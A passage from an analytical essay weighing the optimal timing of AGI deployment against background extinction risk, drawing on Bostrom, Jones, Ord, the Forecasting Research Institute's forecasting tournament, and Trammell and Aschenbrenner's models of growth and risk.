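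If the risk starts at either 20 or 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. It ends exactly when the fast progress does, because slower progress is not worth the further deaths and delay. By then the pause has cut the risk by almost half, to about 10 percent in the first case and 26 percent in the second, so even a well-timed pause can end in a very dangerous deployment.

The actual death rate changes these results less than it changed the earlier ones. Without risk aversion, the best pause rises from 1.3 to about 2.2 years when the starting risk is 50 percent, and stays at no more than 1.3 years when it is 20 percent. The assumed pattern of safety progress matters more here than the death rate.

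The same pattern can favour building AGI faster. Suppose that AGI is five years away, deployment risk is 20 percent, and safety research will cut that risk by 10 percent a year until AGI arrives. If developers can't change the arrival date, the best policy in the model is to pause for three or four months after AGI arrives and deploy after 5.3 years, at a risk of 8.2 percent. If they could have AGI immediately, the best policy is to build it now and then pause for 1.3 years. They would deploy four years sooner, at a risk of 10.5 percent.

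Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It makes sense if the burst of progress is real and doesn't depend on the earlier work. But researchers may need those five years to develop the methods they would use during the pause. If so, someone who hurried to AGI might learn very little in the first few months. The strategy also fails if competition forces developers to skip the pause, because they would have given up the early safety work for nothing.

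### Longer lives and higher incomes

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in which the main benefit of AI is wealth, and most of their models tolerate much less risk. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year that society uses it, and each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. Society chooses how long to go on. (Jones says that he made up the risk figures for illustration.)

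Whether another year of AI is worthwhile depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. People in the United States value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption and puts 1 percent of everyone's future life at risk, so it is worthwhile only while the ratio is below 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy it matters more.

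How quickly well-being rises with consumption depends on a number called γ. With a γ of 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. With a γ of 2 or more, the benefit of extra consumption falls so fast that well-being can never exceed a fixed limit.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
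| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, society shouldn't use the AI at all in any of these cases, because the critical ratio falls to 5 and the ratio for Americans is already higher.

Even infinite wealth doesn't justify much risk if well-being has an upper limit. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, infinite wealth would raise the average American's well-being from 6 to 7, so they should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction for it. But if AI doubled the length of their life without making them richer, it would double their total lifetime well-being, and they should accept a risk of up to 50 percent if future years aren't discounted. Jones finds that large existential risks can become bearable if AI reduces mortality, because longer life is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

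*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden 2024) extended the model so that a pause could make AI safer. The original table of best pauses contained a coding error. With the code corrected in 2025, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how much existential risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might refuse to develop transformative AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. The planner favours the gamble only if well-being can grow without limit as people get richer. This agrees with Jones's results for a γ of 2 or more. It doesn't contradict Bostrom, because he weighs extinction against longer lives rather than faster growth. The case for accepting a high deployment risk therefore depends on AI delivering radical life extension,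 because an economic boom would not be enough.

### Would AI kill the people it was meant to save?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that more people would die if a safe superintelligence were delayed. They reply that an unsafe one "kills exactly the same people". Someone dying of cancer gains nothing from an early deployment that kills them along with everyone else.

The timing model already accounts for this, because a death during the delay counts as a loss only if deployment would have worked. Earlier deployment would have saved only 1 in 20 of the people who die while waiting if the deployment risk is 95 percent, and 4 in 5 if it is 20 percent. So the point is nearly decisive for anyone as sure of failure as Yudkowsky and Soares are, but weak for anyone who puts the risk at 20 percent. Even in Bostrom's version of the model, it is best to wait more than 15 years if the risk starts at 95 percent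 and falls by a tenth each year. Deploying at 95 percent is best only when safety research makes almost no progress.

Other ways of saving people who are now dying would also lower the threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares think that brain preservation, for example, offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. If it worked for half of the people who die during a delay, today's threshold would fall from 6 to about 3 percent. On the forum, Bostrom agreed that current methods have a reasonable chance of working, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. That chance is a good reason for individuals to sign up, but unless many more people do, brain preservation will not prevent many of the deaths caused by delay.

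### Existing people and future generations

On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths barely affect the best time to deploy. Suppose that humanity could flourish for a billion years. A year's delay would lose a billionth of that future, while cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. The safety gain would therefore be worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom made this kind of argument in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which is why his recent paper surprised many readers. (In practice, extinction risks from other causes would make such a long wait a bad idea.)

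Some people find this reasoning repellent because it gives almost no weight to everyone now alive. One defender of Bostrom's paper argued on the forum that most people care far more about themselves and their families than about the distant future. He cited falling birth rates, the failure to cut carbon emissions, and a survey in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Governments also spend much more on current citizens than on future ones.

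But the strict person-affecting view requires caring only about living people, which goes further than caring more about them. A critic in the same discussion imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, even though it would shorten nobody's life. The critic also pointed out that if earlier generations had cared only about their own lifespans, they should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim hope of immortality. These are strong objections to setting policy by the strict view alone.

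Another reader compared two ways of taking a 97 percent risk. In the first, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 percent of people are certain to die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both, but the second leaves survivors who can have descendants. Most people would regard the second as mass murder, and the reader argued that the first must be worse. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but neither explains why the loss of all future generations should not matter.

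Bostrom told his critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one of several moral theories given weight in a "moral parliament". The paper also states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström considers these caveats inadequate. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which an author advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. If readers object to the reckless policies that the paper seems to support, Bostrom can reply that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. Häggström dreads the paper reaching policymakers. He also objects that the paper measures what people would gain in years of good life and largely ignores what they want.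 He expects that most people, if asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life, would think the question absurd.

His remedy is informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, since he admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly complain that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Bostrom answered a related objection by arguing that people can analyse the trade-offs without settling who should decide, just as a patient can consult the odds before choosing surgery. He is right about that, but a patient who dislikes the odds can refuse the operation, and most of the people whose lives are at stake in AI deployment have so far had no comparable choice.

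Giving even a little weight to future generations changes the best timing considerably. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also calculated the best delay if people were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at deployment falls from 18.6 to about 6 percent. People alive today would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

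The trade is even better at the actual death rate. With the same initial risk of 20 percent, the best delay for people alive today is 8.4 years. Waiting 15 years instead would lower the average person's chance of living to see a successful deployment from 85 to 82 percent, and the risk of extinction from 8.3 to 4.1 percent.

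## How large is the extinction risk from causes other than AI?

Published estimates of extinction risk from non-AI causes range from about 0.001 to 0.16 percent a year. If safety research cuts deployment risk by a tenth each year, the threshold formula gives acceptable deployment risks of about 0.01 to 1.6 percent, which is fairly low even at the top of the range. There is good evidence that natural risks are very small, but estimates of human-made risks, which make up most of the total, are largely guesswork.

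### Natural risks

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and diseases. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and the same reasoning then gives a probable upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

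These are upper limits rather than best guesses. Unlike a list of known hazards, the method includes natural dangers that nobody has thought of.

One objection is that only survivors can look back on humanity's record, so it would appear unbroken even if early humans had faced terrible odds and been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the survivors of a very dangerous world would mostly be those who developed science unusually early, so they would look back on a short history, and ours is long. In their simplest model, correcting for this bias less than doubles their upper limits on the risk. The argument fails only if science almost never develops in under about 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because some human groups were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before others. Their limits also fit the fossil record, in which mass extinctions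 occur about once every 30 million years.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Air travel can now spread a natural disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid's impact for a nuclear attack. Humanity's long survival is also almost no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, because both are too recent.

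### Human-made risks

Estimates of these dangers rely mostly on expert judgment. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He gave another 1 in 30 to unforeseen human-made dangers, such as those from technologies not yet invented. His total for all causes was 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 for AI, which leaves roughly 7 percent for everything else.

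Ord reviewed these risks in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but gave no new numbers. He explained that he had rounded the original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed by that much. He had already warned readers in his book not to treat the figures as precise (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*).

The largest attempt to collect such judgments was a 2022 forecasting tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. Both figures include the risk from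 AI.

The two groups also disagreed about the other risks. On nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median extinction risk by 2100 of 0.55 percent among 13 nuclear experts and 0.074 percent among superforecasters. On pathogens, both natural and engineered, Williams reports 1.01 percent among seven specialists, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012 percent. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is about three times the specialists' figure for all pathogens, but his figure for nuclear war is well below that of the nuclear experts, so he isn't more pessimistic about every risk.

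Adding up these forecasts, along with the superforecasters' tiny figure for natural disasters, gives a non-AI extinction risk by 2100 of about 0.09 percent for superforecasters and 1.6 percent for experts. Subtracting each group's AI forecast (0.38 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for AI experts, according to Hadshar's summary of the AI results) from its total gives higher figures, 0.62 and 3 percent. The difference may come from dangers that the tournament didn't ask about separately, or from inconsistent answers to separate questions. Both methods are approximate, because medians can't simply be added or subtracted and different experts answered different questions.

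### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Superforecasters put the chance of a non-AI catastrophe by 2100 at nearly 6 percent and the chance of non-AI extinction at 0.09 percent, a ratio of about 65. Mistakenly using the catastrophe figure in the formula would give a threshold of about 0.8 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

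People most often confuse catastrophe with extinction when they consider nuclear war. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year and one such war in a thousand would kill everyone. The annual extinction risk from nuclear war is then 0.001 percent. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, that justifies a deployment risk of about 0.01 percent. Treating every nuclear war as an extinction would raise that figure to 9 percent.

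Forecasters thought even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors, partly because most of the targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. The main route to extinction is a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail for years. One team of climate modellers estimates that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, while another expects much less smoke and a milder effect. Even the worse estimate leaves billions alive. Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction.

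The experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8 percent, twice the superforecasters' 4 percent, but their forecast for extinction from one was about seven times as high. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end in extinction, which is roughly 1 in 15 for the experts and 1 in 50 for the superforecasters. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen after a nuclear war.

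Even so, if nuclear war is likely enough, it can pose a greater extinction risk than natural causes do, even if each war has only a small chance of causing extinction. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between 1 in 3 and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if a nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the natural rate.

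Catastrophes that leave survivors also matter, because some could lead to a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Ord's estimates include such collapses, unlike the tournament's extinction forecasts. These catastrophes also slightly raise the death rate of people alive today. If they happened as often as the superforecasters predict and each killed a fifth of humanity, they would add about 0.015 percentage points to the average person's annual risk of death, compared with about 0.75 percent from ordinary causes.

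### From estimates to thresholds

The table converts each estimate to a yearly hazard and applies the formula to it, assuming deployment risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The highest estimate comes from an informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference. Participants put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percent from superintelligent AI.

| Estimate | Non-AI extinction risk | Yearly hazard (b) | Deploy when risk falls to | Wait from 20% |
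|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only, probable limit | n/a | Below 1 in 870,000 | Below 0.001% | Over 97 years |
| Superforecasters, separate risks added up | 0.09% by 2100 | 1 in 86,000 | 0.01% | 75 years |
| Superforecasters, total minus AI | 0.62% by 2100 | 1 in 13,000 | 0.08% | 55 years |
| Experts, separate risks added up | 1.6% by 2100 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% | 46 years |
| Experts, total minus AI | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.4% | 39 years |
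| Ord, all existential catastrophes | 7% in a century | 1 in 1,400 | 0.7% | 33 years |
| 2008 conference, total minus AI | 14% by 2100 | 1 in 600 | 1.6% | 25 years |

Excluding the first row, which covers only natural causes, the highest threshold is about 140 times the lowest, but the longest wait is three times the shortest. All the estimates support waiting for decades if extinction is the only background risk that counts, research keeps making progress at this rate and no rival deploys first. Slower progress would change the answer considerably. If the rate were 2 percent a year, the threshold would be 3.5 percent using Ord's estimate and 7.6 percent using the 2008 survey's.

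Some defenders of faster deployment would need an annual background risk of 1 percent to justify it on extinction grounds alone, which is about six times the highest figure here. Even these thresholds assume that a successful AI removes every other risk.

### Why the evidence is weak

Nobody has records of other civilisations that built nuclear weapons or learned to engineer viruses, so researchers cannot estimate the extinction risk from these technologies the way a doctor estimates how long a patient with pancreatic cancer will live. The doctor may be wrong about a particular patient, but records of thousands of people who had the same disease at a similar stage show how often such patients die within a year, and new cases keep correcting that figure.

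Forecasters in the tournament therefore struggled to choose a starting point. No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity, so most began from a base rate of zero and adjusted it for near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. But they disagreed about which incidents counted and how close each had come to war. They had more history for natural epidemics. Most teams thought that diseases killing over 1 percent of the population within five years had occurred at a rate of roughly 0.3 percent a year. But no human epidemic has come close to killing everyone, so this history is a poor guide to the chance of extinction.

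The answers also depend on who is asked. The institute recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams cautions that its biological experts aren't representative of their field. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens. This may partly reflect sound reasoning about how fragile civilisation is, and partly a general tendency to expect disaster. Either way, someone who is unusually worried about deployment risk is likely to give a high estimate of b too.

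The wording of the question can matter even more. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that, in a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, because the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it.

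The forecasters' track records don't show whose estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines the 38 of 172 questions with known answers and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting no change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much through discussion.

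The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys don't replace these figures. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk* asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, not about extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, covers harm caused by AI.

Weak evidence is not a reason to treat b as zero. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate and the superforecasters' lowest figure are equally likely to be right should use their average, about 0.04 percent a year, which gives a threshold of nearly 0.4 percent. The higher estimate accounts for almost all of that average, so even a modest chance that it is right matters.

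The comparison with medicine works much better for ordinary deaths than for extinction. Death rates by age are based on millions of cases, so everyone can agree roughly how many people will die next year. But people disagree about the size of the extinction risk from causes other than AI, which corresponds to the severity of the disease in this comparison.

### Is the danger growing?

Experts generally think human-made risks now far exceed natural ones, but they don't agree that every non-AI risk is rising. In his 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, that from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for pandemics was mixed.

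The climate outlook has improved mostly because the worst cases have become less likely. Emissions are heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

On nuclear war, Ord pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had provided about 45 percent of the field's funding. He thought stockpiles would probably grow, which would weaken his reason for keeping the nuclear estimate low.

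For pandemics, the record speed of Covid vaccine development and better methods of detecting new pathogens are encouraging. But more people are gaining the ability to make dangerous viruses, partly with help from AI. New biological dangers also keep appearing. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, because they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

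The tournament forecasts imply that the yearly risk of nuclear extinction will rise. Superforecasters gave it a 0.001 percent chance by 2030, 0.01 percent by 2050 and 0.074 percent by 2100. These figures imply a yearly risk about ten times as high in the second half of the century as before 2030, while the experts' forecasts imply a rise by a factor of three or four. Yet both groups' forecasts also imply that the yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe will fall somewhat in the second half of the century. The forecasters may expect future arsenals to be more destructive, or they may find it hard to give consistent answers about such small probabilities.

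If the hazard is rising, the table overstates b for the next few years and understates it later. The near-term figure matters most to a developer deciding whether to wait one more year, and it is extremely small by the superforecasters' estimates. The hazard need not keep rising forever. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, it first rises as new technologies arrive, then falls as people grow richer and choose to spend more on safety.

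## Would faster AI development lower the total risk?

Background risk is a reason to hurry only if AI would remove it. There is a good theoretical argument that faster technological progress in general makes humanity safer in the long run. The argument is weaker for speeding up AI alone, because AI may help people make weapons before it can protect anyone from them, and because faster development doesn't reduce the risk of deployment itself.

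### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the argument for general progress, and the 2024 version of their paper builds its model in stages. In the first stage, the hazard rate of existential catastrophe depends only on the world's level of technology. Each level brings some dangers, such as knowing how to engineer viruses, and some protections, such as vaccines. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and humanity's chance of surviving is e^(−X).

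Technology passes through each level once, so a level contributes to X an amount equal to

hazard rate at that level × time spent there.

Suppose humanity has to get through a 50-year stage with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe during the stage is 9.5 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 4.9 percent. People living through the faster version might still conclude that speed had made the world less safe, because they would see dangerous inventions arrive sooner.

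Halting development is the worst policy in this model, because the hazard persists and eventually causes a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

All this assumes that the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough for X to be finite. If it doesn't, humanity eventually dies out however fast progress is, and faster progress may only make extinction happen sooner.

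### Richer societies buy more safety

The second stage of the model gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and x the share of this that it does consume. The rest goes on safety. Then

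hazard rate = δ × A^α × x^β,

where δ is a constant, α measures how quickly new technology adds danger, and β how quickly sacrifices reduce it. New technology always makes the world more dangerous here unless somebody pays for protection.

While society is poor, its best policy is to consume everything, and the hazard rises. As it grows richer, it spends more and more on protection, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. In this model, faster development helps in two ways. It shortens the dangerous period, and it leads people to spend more on protecting the future because they expect a better one.

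Long-term survival requires two conditions. First, β must be greater than α, which means society could make itself safer by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. Second, the benefit of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer (γ above 1 in Jones's model).

In the paper's simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at a little under 0.2 percent about 25 years from now, and then declines. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onward. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that to 65.7 percent, because humanity would skip about 1.1 percent of risk. So even in a model that favours speed, the leap is not worth taking if it carries more than a 1.1 percent risk of its own. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak isn't a forecast.)

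### Risk from the advance itself

The third stage of the model covers transition risks, including deployment risk. In this stage, the hazard depends on the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries the same risk whenever it arrives, so speed doesn't affect the total risk. Doubling the speed multiplies the total by about 1.4 if ζ is 1.5, and by about 0.7 if ζ is 0.5.

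In slides presented in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give building an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of this kind of risk. In the simplest case, then, developing such an AI faster doesn't make it safer. If developers make more mistakes when they hurry, ζ is above 1 and faster development raises the risk.

A good safety policy can change this. With the simulation's numbers, once society has begun paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 5. But the limit is this high only if the same safety spending protects against many experiments at once, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the effect. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases offers this kind of shared protection, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. AI safety seems to fall between the two, since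 developers can share methods but still have to test each system.

In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner released a newer version of the paper, which concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But the safest growth rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. The newsletter still concludes that risk is "outrun" rather than eliminated by waiting. This doesn't follow, because going faster than the safest rate adds risk. The model doesn't show whether AI development is above or below that rate.

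### Why speeding up AI alone is different

The result for general progress holds only if every technology and safeguard that affects the hazard speeds up together. Suppose that people will be able to design a deadly virus in 10 years and defend against it in 15, and that the hazard is 1 percent a year between those dates. The five-year gap carries a risk of about 5 percent. If everything goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to two and a half years and the risk halves. But if only virus design goes twice as fast, the gap grows to ten years and the risk nearly doubles.

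Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example. Safety improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of long-term survival falls from a positive number to zero.

AI could easily cause this kind of imbalance. It can speed up design work on a computer much more than it can speed up clinical trials, vaccine factories or legislation. But it could also make societies richer and help with defensive research, so the imbalance isn't inevitable.

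The model also assumes governments choose the right amount of safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this estimate leaves out a great deal, such as the consumption people forgo because of regulation. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal.

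Greater wealth may not lower the risk. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman objected that countries afraid of being conquered will build dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner also think that poor coordination, or AI systems whose values become fixed too early, could keep the risk from falling.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their work isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They support well-targeted safety measures that do little harm to progress in general. A pause limited to the most advanced AI might qualify, although it would sacrifice a lot of growth if AI were about to become the main source of it.

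An alternative is to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of this approach could be quite valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon.

### Weaker AI on the way to protective AI

Critics of the case for speed argue that AI will make engineered pandemics more likely before it makes them less likely. Nobody yet knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. If AI enables a century of progress in biology within a decade, people could learn how in the 2030s, even if every AI system refuses to help with weapons, because the general science would be enough. An AI that could reliably stop anyone from misusing that knowledge might need so much control over people's lives that humanity would no longer be in charge.

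Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model suggests a reply to the first part of this argument. If the knowledge is coming anyway, gaining it over a decade could carry less total risk than gaining it over a century, even though each year would be more dangerous. The critics therefore also need to show that defences and laws would speed up less than the science, a difference nobody has measured.

Protective AI could plausibly lag behind AI that can speed up biology, because trials, factories and laws take time that faster computation doesn't remove. A short lag would leave little time for a biological disaster, but also little time to work on alignment. The scenarios in which AI adds least to biological risk may therefore be those with the highest deployment risk.

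The recent evidence mostly concerns what AI could help people do rather than attacks it has enabled. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh reviewed it in his May 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury). Language models give more people access to specialist knowledge, and biological design tools can help with the engineering. Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. He concludes that a lack of capability, not a lack of attempts, has kept the death toll so low, and that AI may be weakening that constraint.

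AI developers take the possibility seriously. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" from AI than in 2023. These are informed judgments, but they don't show how much the risk has risen, and a greater risk of deadly attacks does not necessarily mean a greater risk of extinction.

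The same tools can help defenders. Leigh points out that better modelling improves vaccine design as well as pathogen design. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could disguise the genetic sequences of known toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed them. The team then helped update the software, and the new version caught most of the disguised sequences. Defences improved quickly in that case, but only because the people who found the weakness wanted to fix it.

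If weaker AI does raise the hazard, that is a reason not to hurry into the dangerous period, but to leave it quickly once it has begun. Suppose the extinction hazard rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year for the three years before a protective system is ready. Those years then add about 1.2 percentage points of risk, which should be included in the total along with deployment risk. But the higher hazard also makes waiting more dangerous. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the acceptable-risk threshold rises from 1.0 to 4.8 percent, assuming that the higher hazard would continue without deployment and that deployment would end it.

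### If death rates change before deployment

Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise the death rate than to lower it. They could spread bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones or help start a major war, while new medicines would still need long trials and then years to reach most of the world.

The table shows how such changes affect the best pause in his multiphase model, assuming AGI is ready now and safety improves quickly at first, then slowly.

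| Annual death rate during the pause | Pause if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 5% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Stays at 2.5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Falls to 0.07%, with less discounting of the future | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

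Doubling Bostrom's baseline death rate of 2.5 percent a year halves the best pause when deployment risk starts at 20 percent and has no effect when it starts at 50 percent. But in a world of 8 billion people, that doubling would mean about 200 million extra deaths a year. The actual death rate is about 0.75 percent, and even twice that is well below Bostrom's baseline. So a moderate rise in deaths from AI misuse is a fairly weak reason to shorten a pause, unless the misuse also brings a risk of extinction.

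A fall in the death rate can matter much more, especially to people who don't discount the future heavily. Even the expectation of a fall can matter. Bostrom suggests that waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, without AGI. He reasons that their risk of dying during the wait would be lower than today's risk of dying within ten years. He expects this kind of breakthrough mainly if AGI is still several decades away.

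### Other ways to lower background risk

Other ways of reducing background risk weaken the case for early deployment, just as an existing treatment weakens the case for an untested drug. For pandemics, Leigh lists measures that make attacks harder, such as screening DNA orders and securing laboratories, and measures that limit the damage, such as wastewater monitoring, rapid tests and vaccine designs quickly adaptable to new diseases. Arms control could reduce the danger from nuclear weapons and state biological programmes. Narrow AI tools could help with several of these tasks without the risks of a general superintelligence.

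By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics account for about half of the non-AI existential risk over the next century. Halving the pandemic risk would cut the non-AI total from about 7 to 5.3 percent. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the threshold would then fall from 0.7 to 0.5 percent. Similarly, on the person-affecting view, if advances in ordinary medicine reduced today's death rate by a third, the threshold for people now alive would fall from about 6 to 4 percent.

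Supporters of faster AI can reply that these measures are slow and incomplete. Screening may stop a terrorist who has to buy DNA, but a government with money, trained staff and secrecy can often get around simple controls. Treaties depend on rivals who may not trust one another. Countries also underinvest in protection that benefits everyone, and they lose interest between emergencies. As Leigh notes, the world was badly prepared for Covid despite warnings from SARS, MERS and Ebola.

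Narrow tools also have limits. An AI that designs proteins for vaccines may also help someone design a weapon. And almost half of Ord's total for non-AI risk comes from dangers that nobody has foreseen, which are hard to screen for, whereas a superintelligence might be able to deal with them as they appeared.

The slowness of other measures is a weak objection to them if extinction is the only background risk that counts, because the best wait before deploying AI is then often several decades, which is long enough to build vaccine factories and negotiate treaties. The objection is much stronger if ordinary deaths count, or if a rival will deploy within a year or two. Incomplete measures still help, but governments have to carry them out, and a measure that won't be carried out is not a good reason to delay AI.

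### Will the danger ever pass?

Ord, like Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit before him, thinks humanity may be living through a "time of perils", a uniquely dangerous period that will end in either catastrophe or lasting safety. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect lasting safety. His paper *High Risk, Low Reward* (summarized in Harris 2023) challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

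If the risk stays at 1 in 6 every century, which is Ord's estimate for the next one, humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries. Eliminating all the risk in the next century would raise that to six, which is valuable but not astronomical. If the danger is temporary, eliminating the next century's risk could let humanity survive for millions of years.

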